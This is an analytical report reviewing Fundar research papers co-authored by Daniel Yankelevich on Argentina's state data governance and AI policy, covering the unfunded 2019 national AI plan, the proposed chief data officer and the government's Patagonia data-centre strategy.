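# Daniel Yankelevich's Fundar papers on data and artificial intelligence policy in Argentina

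## The author, Fundar and Argentina's AI policy from 2018 to 2024

Daniel Yankelevich is an Argentine computer scientist who works on data and artificial intelligence (AI) policy at Fundar, a research centre in Buenos Aires. Between 2023 and 2025 he and his colleagues published a plan for how the national government should manage its data, a journal article on Argentina's place in the production of AI, and a national survey of AI use. Each work has at least five authors, so the claims are not Yankelevich's alone.

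From 2018 onwards, three governments of different parties each announced a major AI initiative, but by the end of 2024 none had carried theirs out. The papers respond to this history.

### Yankelevich and Fundar

Yankelevich studied computer science at ESLAI, a Latin American computing school in Argentina, earned a doctorate at the University of Pisa and did postdoctoral work at North Carolina State University. According to Fundar's biographical page *Daniel Yankelevich* (2020), he has worked in both universities and business. He was a founding partner and chief executive of Practia, a Latin American group of consulting and information technology companies. He directs the Data and Business programme at Torcuato Di Tella University, and he has advised Argentina's science ministry and the Sadosky Foundation, where he dealt with technology transfer (getting research results into use).

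The journal article *Oportunidades para la Argentina en la cadena de valor de la IA* (Luvini, Juara and colleagues, 2025) lists him as principal researcher in Fundar's data area. Its one connection to his earlier advisory work is the Sadosky Foundation, which he and his co-authors name among the bodies that could link laboratories with companies.

Fundar is a nonprofit that depends on its founder, Sebastián Ceria, for funding. Ceria is a mathematician who taught at Columbia Business School and in 1998 started Axioma, a financial risk firm in New York. According to Fundar's *Sebastián Ceria* (2021), he later ran Qontigo, which combined Axioma's tools with the STOXX and DAX stock indices. In *Fundar's Mission*, Ceria writes that he finances the centre's operations so that the team need not depend on third parties who might limit its agenda.

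Ceria writes that independence does not make Fundar neutral, and that he wants a government that is "both big and smart". Fundar's own page lists public advocacy as one of its three roles, alongside applied research and technical assistance to governments. The papers are therefore likely to favour an active state. That leaning is worth keeping in mind when checking their evidence, but it does not by itself justify discounting it.

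### What he signed

Yankelevich's name is on four Fundar publications that matter here, the first of them only as background.

- *De Ushuaia a La Quiaca: byte por byte* (2023) is a paper on what very large data sets could do for the tourism sector. Yankelevich is the first of nine authors.
- The plan for state data dates from October 2023. Luvini, Dias and colleagues (2023), in *Hacia un Estado Inteligente*, drew on interviews with people who had led data projects in the national government, on documents from a network of state data workers, and on foreign examples. The five authors are Paula Luvini, Juan Manuel Dias, Mariana Kunst, Juan Pablo Ruiz Nicolini and Yankelevich.
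- The article on AI production reached the journal *Revista Estado y Políticas Públicas* in February 2025 and came out in its issue for May to September. Luvini, Juan Gabriel Juara, Juan O'Farrell, Kunst and Yankelevich combined a literature review with a reading of four Latin American strategies, official documents and seven interviews.
- The survey is from 2025 too. Avenburg, Bendersky and colleagues (2025), in *Encuesta Nacional sobre Adopción de IA en Argentina*, surveyed individuals in August and September of that year. Eight of the thirteen authors, Yankelevich included, give Fundar as their affiliation. The other five, among them Eduardo Levy Yeyati, belong to CEPE, the economic policy centre at Di Tella.

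Kunst, who coordinates the data area, also signed all four, and Luvini is listed first on both policy papers. The bylines don't identify either paper's argument as chiefly Yankelevich's. CEPE and Fundar say their shared agenda includes promoting "responsible and productive" AI adoption by companies, so their survey measures something they also want to increase.

Fundar also published texts on the same subject that are not by Yankelevich. *Usos inteligentes de datos en el Estado* (September 2024), by Ruiz Nicolini, Kunst and Dias, collects six cases of government data use, such as a system in Mendoza province that estimates which secondary pupils will fail to enrol the following year. The three thank Yankelevich, Luvini and Daniela Risaro for their contributions. *Necesitamos un Estado Inteligente* (2023) is a short manifesto issued as a joint statement by Fundar and CIPPEC, another Argentine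 policy centre. The October 2023 plan grew directly out of it.

### Macri: a plan in the last week

Mauricio Macri's government (2015–2019) started drafting a national AI plan in 2018, partly because Macri wanted Argentina to join the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that sets policy standards. In May 2019, Argentina adopted the OECD's principles on AI along with the members.

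The science secretariat, at that time a part of the education ministry, ran the drafting. More than 400 experts from 45 organisations and 82 companies joined 32 working groups over nine months, by the government's own count in the Ministerio de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia y Tecnología's *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*. The drafters wanted Argentina to lead the region in AI by 2030, and they attached numbers to the ambition:

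- 50 AI experts brought back from abroad
- ten new multidisciplinary research laboratories
- 1,500 professionals trained in AI
- a supercomputing centre able to perform two million billion operations a second
- four pilot projects in the public administration during 2020

None of this was funded. The ministry records only that the science secretariat had asked for a line in the 2020 budget bill, and Luvini and colleagues report in their 2025 article that the line never materialised. They date the public presentation to 6 December 2019, four days before Macri left office.

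Luvini and colleagues also criticize the drafting. Participants told them that the consultation was broad but that the choice of what went into the text looked random. Carolina Aguerre and Maia Levy Daniel had heard much the same in a 2022 evaluation, where interviewees added that practically one person did both the coordinating and the writing. This testimony calls for some care, since participants whose ideas were left out may well find the selection arbitrary. Still, interviewees in both studies gave similar accounts, and the plan's own credits list a single coordinator.

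Their criticism that the plan lacked clear governance needs qualifying, because the plan did set out a structure. An existing board of ministries, which a 2018 decree had put in charge of the country's digital agenda, was to execute the plan year by year. A new AI innovation laboratory, a scientific committee and a committee of unions, companies and universities were to support it. But the drafters assigned the same job twice, making the board responsible for execution and, a page later, the laboratory's director responsible for implementation. The laboratory did not exist yet, and half of the planned structure was unfilled.

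### Fernández: a loan in the last months

Alberto Fernández's government (2019–2023) kept the plan as a "reference document" but did nothing with it. In 2020 his chief of cabinet, Santiago Cafiero, correctly told the Senate that the plan had no administrative structure or approved budget. Technology policy then focused on the pandemic. Former officials told Luvini and colleagues that the government also left the plan unused because it had decided to work AI into every sector's policy without a single coordinating plan.

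An AI programme followed in November 2021 inside the Secretariat of Strategic Affairs. It produced the most concrete proposal of the period, the Argentine Multidisciplinary Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CAMIA). Officials had found that nobody had the authority to coordinate Argentina's scattered AI work and that little research reached companies. CAMIA was meant to fix both problems. It would bring AI specialists together with people who knew a given industry, offer firms solutions they could install, and coordinate discussion of regulation. The planners looked at centres in Canada, Brazil, Uruguay and Chile, and recommended starting CAMIA inside an existing autonomous institution with private companies on its board.

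To pay for it, the government applied for a loan from the Inter-American Development Bank in 2022. The bank approved US$35 million in June 2023, but not all of it was for CAMIA, or even for AI. Shortly before the approval, the business newspaper El Cronista reported that the programme had two parts. One would strengthen AI research and connect it with industry. The other would train people and help firms sell abroad across the whole "knowledge economy", meaning software and other industries built on specialist skills. The newspaper also reported that the government wanted people who understood how to program and apply systems like ChatGPT, and did not want to build an Argentine version.

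Besides CAMIA, the loan was to fund three calls for proposals. One, which opened in October 2023, offered consortia of companies and research institutions grants of up to 320 million pesos for AI projects in logistics, mining, bioinformatics and agroindustry. The consortia had to cover 20% of the total cost. Officials extended the deadline to 20 December, ten days after a new government took office. No grants were awarded, and CAMIA was not built.

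Luvini and colleagues blame the failure on a late start, which they attribute partly to disagreements inside the government. The dates support this explanation. Fernández was halfway through his term before the AI programme existed, and the bank's approval came six months before the term ended. In September 2023 the Chief of Cabinet's Office, which coordinates the national ministries, set up an interministerial group on AI to design a comprehensive strategy. The group first met on 9 November, a month before Fernández left office.

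### Milei: the first year

Javier Milei took office in December 2023 and talked about AI far more than either predecessor. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Apple and Tesla, and he and his advisers said that Argentina would become a global AI hub. The strategy was to attract investment in data centres and keep AI free of regulation. Since Argentina had no AI regulation to repeal, Luvini and colleagues take the second part to mean that the government would not introduce any.

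When they finished their text in January 2025, they had found no announced data centre investment and no deregulation bill. In December 2024 Milei opened the government's AI week, where the most concrete measure they found was a prize of US$5,000 plus computing hours on the Clementina supercomputer. That month the government also announced a nuclear energy plan to power AI data centres, but it published no document. Members of Congress filed more than 25 AI bills during 2024 and passed none.

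Milei's government also did not take up the previous government's CAMIA, call for consortia or bank loan, which remained unspent. It froze most of the funding of the national research and innovation agency. Between 2016 and 2022 that agency had given 17 academic centres 320 million pesos for AI-related work, and had funded AI projects by 82 companies and individual developers. Luvini and colleagues write that the number of recipients, already small, fell to zero.

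Fundar favours a strong state and is writing here about a president who wants a weak one, and its verdict that the cuts were weakening local AI capacity "to the extreme" is a judgement. The government could easily have rebutted the plainer claims behind that verdict, if they were false, by pointing to an investment, a bill or a disbursement. One year is also a short time to judge a government by, and Macri and Fernández had four each.

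### Does Argentina have a national AI plan?

Luvini and colleagues report that the OECD recorded Argentina in 2022 as having a complete AI strategy, a description they reject. In the foreword to *Apertura de oportunidades económicas en Argentina* (October 2025), OpenAI credits the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation with launching a National AI Plan. It lists the plan among the "rails" already in place for the spread of AI, and in the conclusion cites it again as part of a clear policy framework.

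OpenAI was referring to the 2019 plan, since its link leads to a page about that document. The attribution is also wrong, because the science secretariat was part of the education ministry when it wrote the plan. The link contains ChatGPT's tracking tag, which may explain why OpenAI treated a nearly six-year-old document from two governments earlier as current policy.

Luvini and colleagues say the document is not an official plan because it had no budget or administrative resolution, the next government dropped it, and nobody reported progress on its targets. No Argentine government website carries it, and the copy in circulation is on the website of an OECD observatory. They are inconsistent in one passage, where they write that the government approved the plan on its last day. It is unclear what that approval consisted of if there was no resolution.

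The document mostly supports them. In it, the Ministerio de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia y Tecnología describes the task as laying the groundwork for defining a national plan, and leaves the yearly programme of work for the board of ministries to write later. The Fernández government's actions also support them. In September 2023 it ordered a new group to design a strategy, which it would probably not have done if it believed it had inherited one.

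Luvini and colleagues' argument is weakest on the budget. In the same article, they treat Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay as having official strategies, but concede that none of the four documents explicitly assigns money, that Uruguay had yet to settle who would govern its strategy, and that many of the planned actions across the four had not begun. These four countries might therefore fail a test of funding and execution too. They differ from Argentina in that a sitting government in each backed the strategy and published it on an official site, which is the criterion Luvini and colleagues give in a footnote for leaving out Argentina and Mexico.

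They are right by that test, because Argentina wrote a national AI plan in 2019 but no government had put one into force by the end of 2024. The OECD's entry is defensible as a record that a government once produced a plan, but OpenAI is wrong to present the plan as policy in force and to base part of its optimism about the Argentine economy on it.

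## Interviews and foreign examples: the 2023 plan for state data

Luvini and colleagues published their plan for state data in October 2023, the month of the first round of a presidential election, and wrote it for whichever government came next. They complain that the state, one of the country's main producers of data, keeps its data in separate offices that share too little. They want a national chief data officer (CDO), who would be responsible for data policy across the whole government and work directly under the Chief of Cabinet's Office.

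The 2023 plan bases its case for a CDO on the experience of other countries. Its proposals for what the CDO should do draw on interviews with project leaders and material from the state data workers' network (the Red de Daterxs del Estado). The plan doesn't give the number of interviews or say how many interviewees agreed on any point. People who work with data will probably want data policy to be a higher priority, so their agreement on that is weak evidence. Their accounts of practical matters, such as why technical teams break up, are better evidence. The plan calls the result a first approximation to a diagnosis, which seems right.

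### The Smart State and its numbers

Fundar calls the goal the Smart State (Estado Inteligente), a state that treats its data as an asset and uses them to decide and act. In the manifesto that preceded the plan, Fundar and CIPPEC wrote that such a state knows, remembers and reasons. The plan added a fourth ability, putting the state's plans into action, and by 2024 Ruiz Nicolini and colleagues had added a fifth, planning.

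The verbs describe ordinary administrative work. Knowing means having good information about the people a policy should reach. Remembering means storing documents safely, so that no office asks a citizen for the same birth certificate twice. Reasoning covers sharing data between offices and using it in decisions. Acting means turning the data into targets and measuring whether the policy worked.

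Fundar's mapping found that only 10 of 513 offices in the national administration have any responsibility for storing data at the level of undersecretary or above. The manifesto puts the share at 1.8%, which would be about nine offices. The count shows that data storage is rarely a senior official's job, but it doesn't measure how well the offices do it.

The national audit office counted 2,781 separate computer systems in the national public sector in 2019. Luvini and colleagues cite this count when discussing interoperability, the ability of separate systems to exchange data and use it. But a large state needs many systems, and the count doesn't show how many fail to connect. Luvini and colleagues also cite a World Economic Forum estimate that data sharing in the public sector brings benefits worth 0.1% to 1.5% of GDP. The manifesto quotes only the higher figure.

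### The emergency income: households or people?

The plan's main example is the Ingreso Familiar de Emergencia (IFE), a payment of 10,000 pesos (then about US$150) that the government created during the March 2020 lockdown. It was for informal and domestic workers, the unemployed and the self-employed on low incomes. Luvini and colleagues write that officials planned for about 4 million households, that 13.4 million signed up, and that 8.9 million remained after checks. They do not say what the last two figures count.

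The payment's 13.4 million applicants and 8.9 million recipients were individuals, but the official estimates counted families. Gené (2022), in *La épica de la urgencia y los límites del Estado*, interviewed the officials who designed the payment. The economy and labour ministries had estimated 3 million recipients from a household survey, the social security agency had estimated 3.6 million from its own records, and the most generous projection was 4 million. All of these figures counted families because only one member of each family group could collect, with priority for women, a rule set out in *Ingreso Familiar de Emergencia* (2020), a paper by DNEIG at the economy ministry. Notife's *Casi el 20% de la población cobró el IFE* breaks down the individual recipients by age and reports that 52% of all 18- to 24-year-olds received the payment. Official sources also mix the two units, and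 Argentina.gob.ar's *Alcance de la Seguridad Social* (2021) describes the 8.9 million as households.

The comparison is not fair because the one-per-family rule did not hold, and some families had more than one recipient. Officials told Gené that the state's databases could not reliably show who was related to whom. Applicants declared their own addresses and whether they lived alone. An unknown part of the gap between 4 million and 8.9 million therefore consists of relatives who each collected the payment.

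Counting by worker gives a very different result. In *Ingreso Familiar de Emergencia (IFE). De la formulación a la implementación*, Sanchis (2024) used the 2019 household survey to estimate that almost 10 million people belonged to the groups the payment was meant for, which is close to the number who received it. But the money was badly distributed. The number of recipients was 68% of the estimated target in the city of Buenos Aires and 193% in Formosa province. These figures are rough because the survey covers only urban areas and Sanchis extended its results to whole provinces.

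So the state could estimate how many vulnerable workers there were, but it could not group them into families or check each claim without linking its databases. The example is a good argument for interoperability, but a weaker one for the point it illustrates in the plan, that the state doesn't know its population.

A chief data officer could have fixed only some of these problems. Gené also blames an application form that collected too little information and a pandemic that impoverished people who had been getting by. Officials could have checked family ties against every province's civil registry, but the registries were unevenly digitised and there was no time. Even a chief data officer with authority over national offices would have had to negotiate with the provinces for those records.

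### Tourists, counted by their phones

Luvini and colleagues also want officials to supplement administrative records with other sources, and they cite a tourism study whose first author is Yankelevich. *From Ushuaia to La Quiaca*, the study's English summary, describes a joint project between Fundar, the tourism ministry's statistics directorate and a simulation laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires. The team used mobile-device location records from April 2019 to March 2020. They treated each advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise a device, as one person, and the device's usual evening location as that person's home. A trip counted as tourism if it took residents of greater Buenos Aires at least 40 km from home, or anyone else at least 20 km.

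The team then checked the results against existing statistics. The ranking of provinces by number of visits was similar to the one in the household travel survey, with some exceptions. La Pampa ranked much higher in the phone data, probably because people stop there on the way to Patagonia. The survey records a trip's main destination, while the phone data include every stop. At Iguazú National Park, the phone counts differed from the entrance records but followed a similar monthly pattern.

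There is no accurate count of visitors to the Gualeguaychú carnival. The team identified devices within 3 km of the city on carnival dates and estimated which districts their owners came from and how well off those districts were. The method is most useful to a ministry when no such count exists, but its estimates are also hardest to check then.

Fundar goes too far in writing that nobody can link the phone records to a particular individual, because a file showing where a device is each evening comes close to giving a home address, even without a name. The data also leave out people without a suitable phone, which matters less for tourism than it would for a poverty programme. Phone data would not have solved the problems with the emergency income, since they don't show who belongs to which family.

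### From three models to one office

Luvini and colleagues compared three ways of organising data governance to inform the design of the CDO's office. Data governance is the set of rules, offices and procedures that determine who collects, keeps, shares and uses data.

| Model | Examples | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| One CDO | United Kingdom, Spain | A single official directs data governance for the government |
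| Council of ministries | Brazil, United States | Each ministry has a CDO on a council that decides by consensus |
| Separate agency | Australia, Thailand | A body outside the central administration, with some autonomy, does the job |

The argument relies mainly on three of these countries. In Britain, according to the paper's account of a 2021 National Audit Office report, the structures failed because they lacked support across government. Thailand gave its data agency more influence by making it report directly to the prime minister. Brazil put its tax agency and social security institute on the council because they were powerful, but their power came from holding a lot of data, and they kept resisting requests to share it.

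The 2023 plan concludes that a data office needs a clear leader, the support of the ministries and enough power to push its agenda. It therefore proposes a chief data officer (CDO) under the Chief of Cabinet's Office, which already coordinates the ministries.

The second half of that recommendation follows from the cases much better than the first. Britain, the plan's example of failure, had a single CDO. Thailand improved matters while keeping its agency. Brazil's council failed because of who sat on it, which is not an argument against councils in general. All three cases are about political backing, which a council or an agency could also have. Luvini and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the boundaries between the models are blurred, and that the British and Spanish CDOs deal with ministries much as a council would. They call their proposal the most suitable option in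 the introduction but only "a viable solution" in the body of the plan, and they don't justify the stronger claim.

Argentina's own experience in 2020 is better evidence than the foreign examples. That year, a group of ministries and agencies led by the Chief of Cabinet's Office created the emergency income and a wage subsidy for companies. For the wage subsidy, officials told Gené, the tax agency built a new system and matched its records of companies and wages with those of the social security agency. In Brazil, the counterparts of these two agencies blocked data sharing. The officials attributed their cooperation to the emergency, the president's popularity and good relations among many of them, so a CDO could not count on the same in a normal year. Still, the case shows that the Chief of Cabinet's Office can get the major data holders to cooperate when the president wants it to.

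### The other eight tasks

Fundar's English summary arranges the plan as nine tasks, with the creation of the CDO's office first. The rest follow in what the authors call a tentative order of priority:

2. Give data policy a higher rank, with autonomy and stability for the office in charge and a long-term plan that includes the provinces.
3. Assess how well each office manages its data, and compile a catalogue of who produces and who uses them.
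4. Find out what technical skills the state has. It loses staff to private companies, and some interviewees doubted that the courses at the state's own training institute, INAP, were adequate.
5. Keep official statistics credible through quality, impartiality and open data.
6. Spread a data culture, since fragmented databases still limit analysis even though awareness has grown.
7. Improve security and privacy in proportion to the sensitivity of the data, without making security an excuse for not sharing.
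8. Make exchange easier through common protocols, ethical principles and new regulation.
9. Secure continuity across changes of government.

Some of these can run at the same time, such as the work on skills and on security. None has a cost, a deadline or an indicator, although the plan asks the state to measure its own decisions. The authors say in a footnote that officials should classify their data from the start, because offices often cite privacy to withhold data that aren't personal. However, classification is not on the list. Three of the five authors later returned to the subject without Yankelevich in *Guía práctica para la clasificación de datos* (Kunst, Luvini and Dias, 2025).

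The eighth task is the most doubtful, because Argentina already has rules on data exchange. A 2016 decree requires national bodies to give public information to any other public body that asks for it, and a 2018 decree requires them to connect their systems through a module called INTEROPER.AR. Luvini and colleagues acknowledge that offices barely use the module. GDE, the electronic system for government files that dates from 2016, was also compulsory, but it survived changes of government and is now central to how the state works. Luvini and colleagues don't ask why offices adopted GDE but barely use INTEROPER.AR, though the answer would probably have been more useful to a future CDO than the foreign cases.

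Other laws have the opposite effect because they protect the secrecy of tax returns, statistical responses and personal data. Fundar and CIPPEC address this conflict more directly than the plan does. They note that the personal data law bars offices from using data in ways incompatible with its original purpose, which could complicate even the reuse of a birth certificate. They also write that officials tend to see sharing information as a sign of weakness, because information is a source of power.

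### Would the post survive an election?

Continuity comes last on the list, although every other task depends on it. Argentina's president appoints the chief of cabinet and can dismiss them at will, so a CDO who answers to that office is exposed to the turnover the plan criticizes. The plan calls for autonomy and stability but doesn't specify how to provide them, such as whether Congress should create the post by law or whether the CDO should have a fixed term. Its review of the legal framework also omits an earlier bill in the lower house of Congress that proposed a national model of public data governance (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2021).

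The same review includes a possible compromise. The Agency for Access to Public Information, which enforces the personal data law, is self-governing but attached to the Chief of Cabinet's Office. A data agency set up the same way would keep some of the political weight the authors want and have more protection from the next government. They don't consider this option or explain why they prefer a CDO inside the central administration to a separate agency.

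### Reception

An earlier OECD review supports the diagnosis. It found that responsibility for data governance was spread across several Argentine bodies, with tools that seemed to serve technical needs more than strategy. CIPPEC, Fundar's partner in the manifesto, supports the proposed remedy. The manifesto proposes a data office under the "highest authority" in the national administration but does not say which authority that is. CIPPEC's *Gobernanza de datos para la transformación digital del Estado* (2023) proposes strengthening the Chief of Cabinet's Office as the lead body. The two centres had worked out their position together, so CIPPEC's support is not an independent endorsement.

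The clearest citation of the 2023 plan comes from Fundar itself. In 2024, Ruiz Nicolini and colleagues cited it as the source of their proposals. That year INAP also published a literature review, Enrique and Vázquez (2024), in *Gobernanza de datos como base para una Administración Pública inteligente e innovadora*. The title resembles Fundar's vocabulary, but this doesn't prove influence, since "smart" government is a common phrase.

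It is unclear how much attention the press gave the plan, or whether any government has created a national CDO since October 2023. A simple test for the second point, from a CIPPEC checklist (2023), is whether one can clearly identify a single body responsible for data governance in the national state.

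## Comparing national strategies: the 2025 article on Argentina's place in AI production

The 2023 plan dealt with data the state already holds. In their 2025 article, Luvini and colleagues consider what Argentina could produce with data and which parts of the AI industry it could realistically enter. They think Argentine firms could do more complex work than they do now, but that unstable policy holds them back.

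The authors used their seven interviews with people from companies, government and science for the history of Argentine policy. They based their view of what Argentine firms can do on the literature and their own judgement.

### From a basic model to a farmer's screen

A value chain is the series of steps that takes a product from raw inputs to final sale. In the 2025 article, the AI value chain has three steps: building basic models, adapting them, and putting them into finished software.

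One of the article's examples is a model that proposes combinations of agrochemicals from data about crops and soil. First, a company would train a foundation model, a large AI model that others can adapt to many tasks. An Argentine firm could then fine-tune it, training it further on local farm records until its proposals suit local fields. Finally, a software company could build the adapted model into the program farmers use to plan their season, without changing the model.

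| Link | What it needs | Where Argentina stands |
|---|---|---|
| Basic models | Top AI specialists, vast data, enormous computing power, close ties to research | No companies, though research institutions can contribute experimental work |
| Adaptation | AI specialists, people who know the industry, good data from that industry, moderate computing power | Some companies |
| Finished applications | Programmers, with little data or computing power | Some companies |

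The 2025 article identifies four conditions for developing the AI production chain: infrastructure, data, skilled people and research. Basic models need a great deal of all four, while finished applications need little, so a country can start with applications and work back to the more demanding stages. The article advocates this path, which economists call upgrading, for Argentina.

Adaptation looks like the natural next step. The 2025 article gives the example of a tool trained abroad to predict who will be in trouble in a snowstorm, which would be useless in Patagonia without local data and adjustments. Foreign companies are less likely to have those data.

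This placement of Argentina is plausible but thinly documented. The article says Argentine firms work at two of the links, but it doesn't name any or estimate how many there are or what they earn. It also assumes that harder links bring more jobs and exports. That may be true on average, but a simple application with many users can earn more than a sophisticated model with few.

The 2025 article is more cautious about basic models. It mentions arguments for building a national one, such as privacy and better Latin American Spanish, but concludes that very few companies anywhere can afford to compete. A footnote on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that apparently cost far less than its rivals, says it was too early to say whether the barriers to entry had fallen.

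### What the neighbours planned

In the official strategies that the article compares, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay all planned to connect AI research with industry and teach people about AI from school onwards. Chile's strategy was the most specific. The country's science ministry coordinates the work with 14 ministries and other bodies, every action has someone responsible for it, and officials check progress every six months. Brazil's strategy named the institutions in charge but not their specific roles.

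Many of these actions had not started, but the authors reason that if all four strategies include research and training, both are probably important for developing AI. This is weak evidence, because governments read and copy each other's strategies, and an untried plan can't show what works. The same reasoning would also count against infrastructure, one of the authors' own four conditions, because they found concrete plans for it only in Chile.

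The article's finding that none of the four strategies explicitly assigns a budget is also misleading about Brazil. It is correct for the 2021 strategy the article used, but in July 2024 the Brazilian government had presented a new AI plan worth about 23 billion reais (roughly US$4 billion) over four years, including money for a supercomputer. A possible defence is that the new plan was still a proposal when the article was submitted in February 2025. Even so, including it would have helped the article's case, since it shows Argentina's largest neighbour preparing to spend heavily while Argentina cut spending.

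### Acting at two speeds

Because AI changes faster than public debate, the authors propose a two-speed approach (*enfoque bimodal*), in which Argentina debates regulation, bias and privacy at length but acts at once to spread AI use in companies and the state. They ask officials to avoid programmes that the public sector can't run or pay for, which is a sensible lesson from the failures since 2018, but they don't estimate the cost of any of their own proposals.

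The authors want the state to set an example by using AI well. Some national and provincial offices still manage files on paper or keep critical data in spreadsheets, and past government AI projects were isolated and never grew. As a "smart user", the state would know how to choose, buy and install the right tools and train its staff. The authors want a single body to keep projects going from one government to the next. They don't say which body should do this, and they don't mention the chief data officer that three of them had proposed in 2023.

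For research, they recommend a reference centre that would hire the best specialists, connect researchers in Argentina and abroad, and take their work to companies. They regard CAMIA, which the Fernández government planned, as an interesting attempt at this. Chile already has such a centre, CENIA. A centre alone would not be enough, because Argentine computing researchers win posts and grants mostly by publishing papers, so the authors also want changes to pay and incentives at CONICET, the national research council.

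A two-speed approach can let fast decisions settle the slower debates. If a ministry buys a system to rank applicants for a benefit, for example, it has already decided which personal data to use and how much bias to accept. The authors propose no safeguards for the interim, though they found some in the Brazilian and Colombian strategies. Brazil's requires fairness, accountability and transparency in public tenders for algorithms, and Colombia's proposes ethical audits with published results. Argentina could adopt either measure without waiting for a general AI law.

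### Bias, privacy and severe risks

The 2025 article says more about other countries' rules than about the rules Argentina should have. It describes the neighbours' ethical principles, data protection plans and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of AI systems before release. It recommends that Argentina continue to debate proper use, bias and privacy, but does not recommend an outcome.

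The 2025 article does not discuss severe risks from advanced AI, such as people losing control of a system or using one to build weapons. It mentions artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, only as the goal of a race between great powers.

The 2025 article comes closest to the subject in a passage that separates very large models from merely large ones. It says European regulation sets a limit at 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training. That figure is ten times too low. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In July 2025 the European Commission added 10^23 operations as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose at all, but the article was already finished, and its figure doesn't match that one either.

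They also defend 10^24 as the point where new abilities emerge in models, citing a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. In that paper, different abilities emerge at different scales, some at about a hundredth of that size. The mistake doesn't affect the argument about Argentina, where no company trains models that large. But European lawmakers chose their threshold to catch models that might do widespread harm, and the authors treat it only as a measure of size.

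### The government's case

Milei starts his argument from what Argentina already has. In a July 2024 television interview, quoted in Rikap's *Teoría de la dependencia digital* (2026), he said the country had far more young programmers than people imagined, and that nobody noticed because they were paid from abroad. He added that data centres need energy and cold, and that the south offers both, along with large stretches of land. According to El Cronista, Demian Reidel, then head of Milei's council of advisers, told an AI conference that Argentina could become the world's fourth AI hub.

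The last part of the case is light regulation. A company can put a data centre almost anywhere, so it has reason to prefer a country that won't restrict what it does there. According to the critical column *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and Milei’s ethics* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026), the government argues that opening the country completely to such companies could bring a wave of investment and prosperity.

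The foreign ministry published a fuller and more sober version, *Argentina como hub de inteligencia artificial*, in January 2026. The ministry's economists describe the gas of the Vaca Muerta shale field, Patagonia's wind, and a 300-megawatt modular reactor that the Argentine company INVAP has designed. They say cold air would cool the servers and lower costs. They also argue, as Milei's short version does not, that data centres would raise demand for electricity and so bring business to mining, metalworking and makers of turbines and transformers.

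The ministry relies on the RIGI, a 2024 regime that gives large investments tax, customs and currency benefits and promises them stable rules. An investment must be at least US$200 million to qualify. The ministry does not argue for light AI regulation.

### Spending the stock of talent

Luvini and colleagues agree that Argentina has talent but object that the government is using it up. To explain this, they distinguish the stock of people already trained, in companies and laboratories, from the flow of new people whom universities and research groups train each year.

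Today's AI projects rely on people who are already trained, so they can continue while the government cuts university and research budgets. The cuts reduce how many new people are trained, and the shortage appears only years later, as people leave or retire and too few replace them. Private universities can't easily make up the difference, because many of their technical teachers trained at public ones. Teachers also keep up with AI through research, so cutting research lowers the quality of teaching.

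The mechanism is convincing, and it explains how Milei can cut science and still point to plenty of programmers. But the article gives no figures for departures, vacant posts or graduates, so the size of the effect is unknown. The argument is also hard to refute early on, because the damage it predicts is delayed.

Cancillería cites a 29.9% rise in enrolment in science and technology degrees between 2023 and 2024, which counts against the article's argument because it suggests that the cuts did not immediately put students off. But those students still need teachers, and most won't graduate for years. Much of the ministry's other evidence describes what Argentina has already built up, including 16 start-ups worth over US$1 billion and a CONICET archive of research mostly from the past 25 years.

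The dispute over university funding continued after the article was published. In October 2025 Congress overrode Milei's veto of a law that raised university budgets and pay in line with inflation. The government then enacted the law but suspended it until Congress found a way to pay for it.

### What would a data centre leave behind?

The authors' main reply on data centres is that location hardly matters to local users. An Argentine company or research group can rent computing power over the internet at the same price whether the servers are in Patagonia or abroad. This is broadly right, although distance slows some services and some organisations need to keep sensitive data in Argentina.

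They don't oppose data centres, and they even consider small nuclear reactors a promising way to power them in the longer term. They want the government to bargain over four things first:

- **Tax.** A data centre brings in significant direct revenue only if the state taxes the property and the computers inside it.
- **Electricity.** Officials need to check that power stations and the grid can cope with the extra demand. Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore all halted new data centres to protect their supply.
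- **Water and energy efficiency.** Argentina needs specific environmental rules.
- **Training and suppliers.** Investors should commit to training local people and to buying components that Argentine firms can make.

These conditions don't fit the two-speed approach very well. Environmental rules and taxes have to be in place before a company builds, so at least this part of the regulatory debate cannot be slow. The article also never mentions the RIGI, although Congress had passed it the year before. This is a serious gap, because the regime grants tax benefits at the outset and promises not to change the rules later. A government that approves a data centre on those terms may have little left to bargain with.

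The two sides also draw the value chain differently. The article says that focusing only on data centres means aiming at one of the chain's least valuable segments, but its own diagram shows data centres as part of the infrastructure, not as a link in the chain. Cancillería uses a consultancy's version that puts data centre operators on the same level as OpenAI, and energy suppliers at the far end. Neither side measures how much income or employment a data centre would create in Argentina, which would settle the dispute.

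### Announcements since January 2025

When the authors finished writing, no one had announced a data centre investment. Then, on 10 October 2025, the government said that OpenAI had signed a letter of intent with Sur Energy, an Argentine company, for a data centre in Patagonia. The announced investment was up to US$25 billion for 500 megawatts of capacity, with the first 100 due by the end of 2027. OpenAI would buy the computing power but did not plan to invest its own money, according to the Buenos Aires Times article *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash* (2025).

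Eleven months later, in September 2026, the energy industry website Inspenet reported that Sur Energy was still working with the province of Neuquén to find a site for the project and that the final agreement with OpenAI was pending. Argentina's existing data centres were fairly small and mostly in Buenos Aires.

Pampa Energía also wants to build a 500-megawatt data center in Neuquén, powered by Vaca Muerta gas, according to The Next Web's *Tech companies are scouting Argentine Patagonia for AI data centres, Reuters reports*. TechRepublic's *Tech Firms Plan Billion-Dollar AI Data Centers in Patagonia* describes a US$1.4 billion project by FlexDomes and a US$3 billion one by Green Capital, and warns that the region's grid and network connections need major upgrades first. All of these projects were still under discussion in September 2026.

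Leila Miller reported in Reuters' *Tech companies look to Argentina’s windswept Patagonia to build massive data centers* (2026) that Amazon was moving ahead in Chile and Google was building in Uruguay. An adviser to data centre developers told Miller that having power "is not enough". Some investors may wait for the 2027 presidential election and are also watching Milei's proposal for a "Super RIGI" with larger tax cuts.

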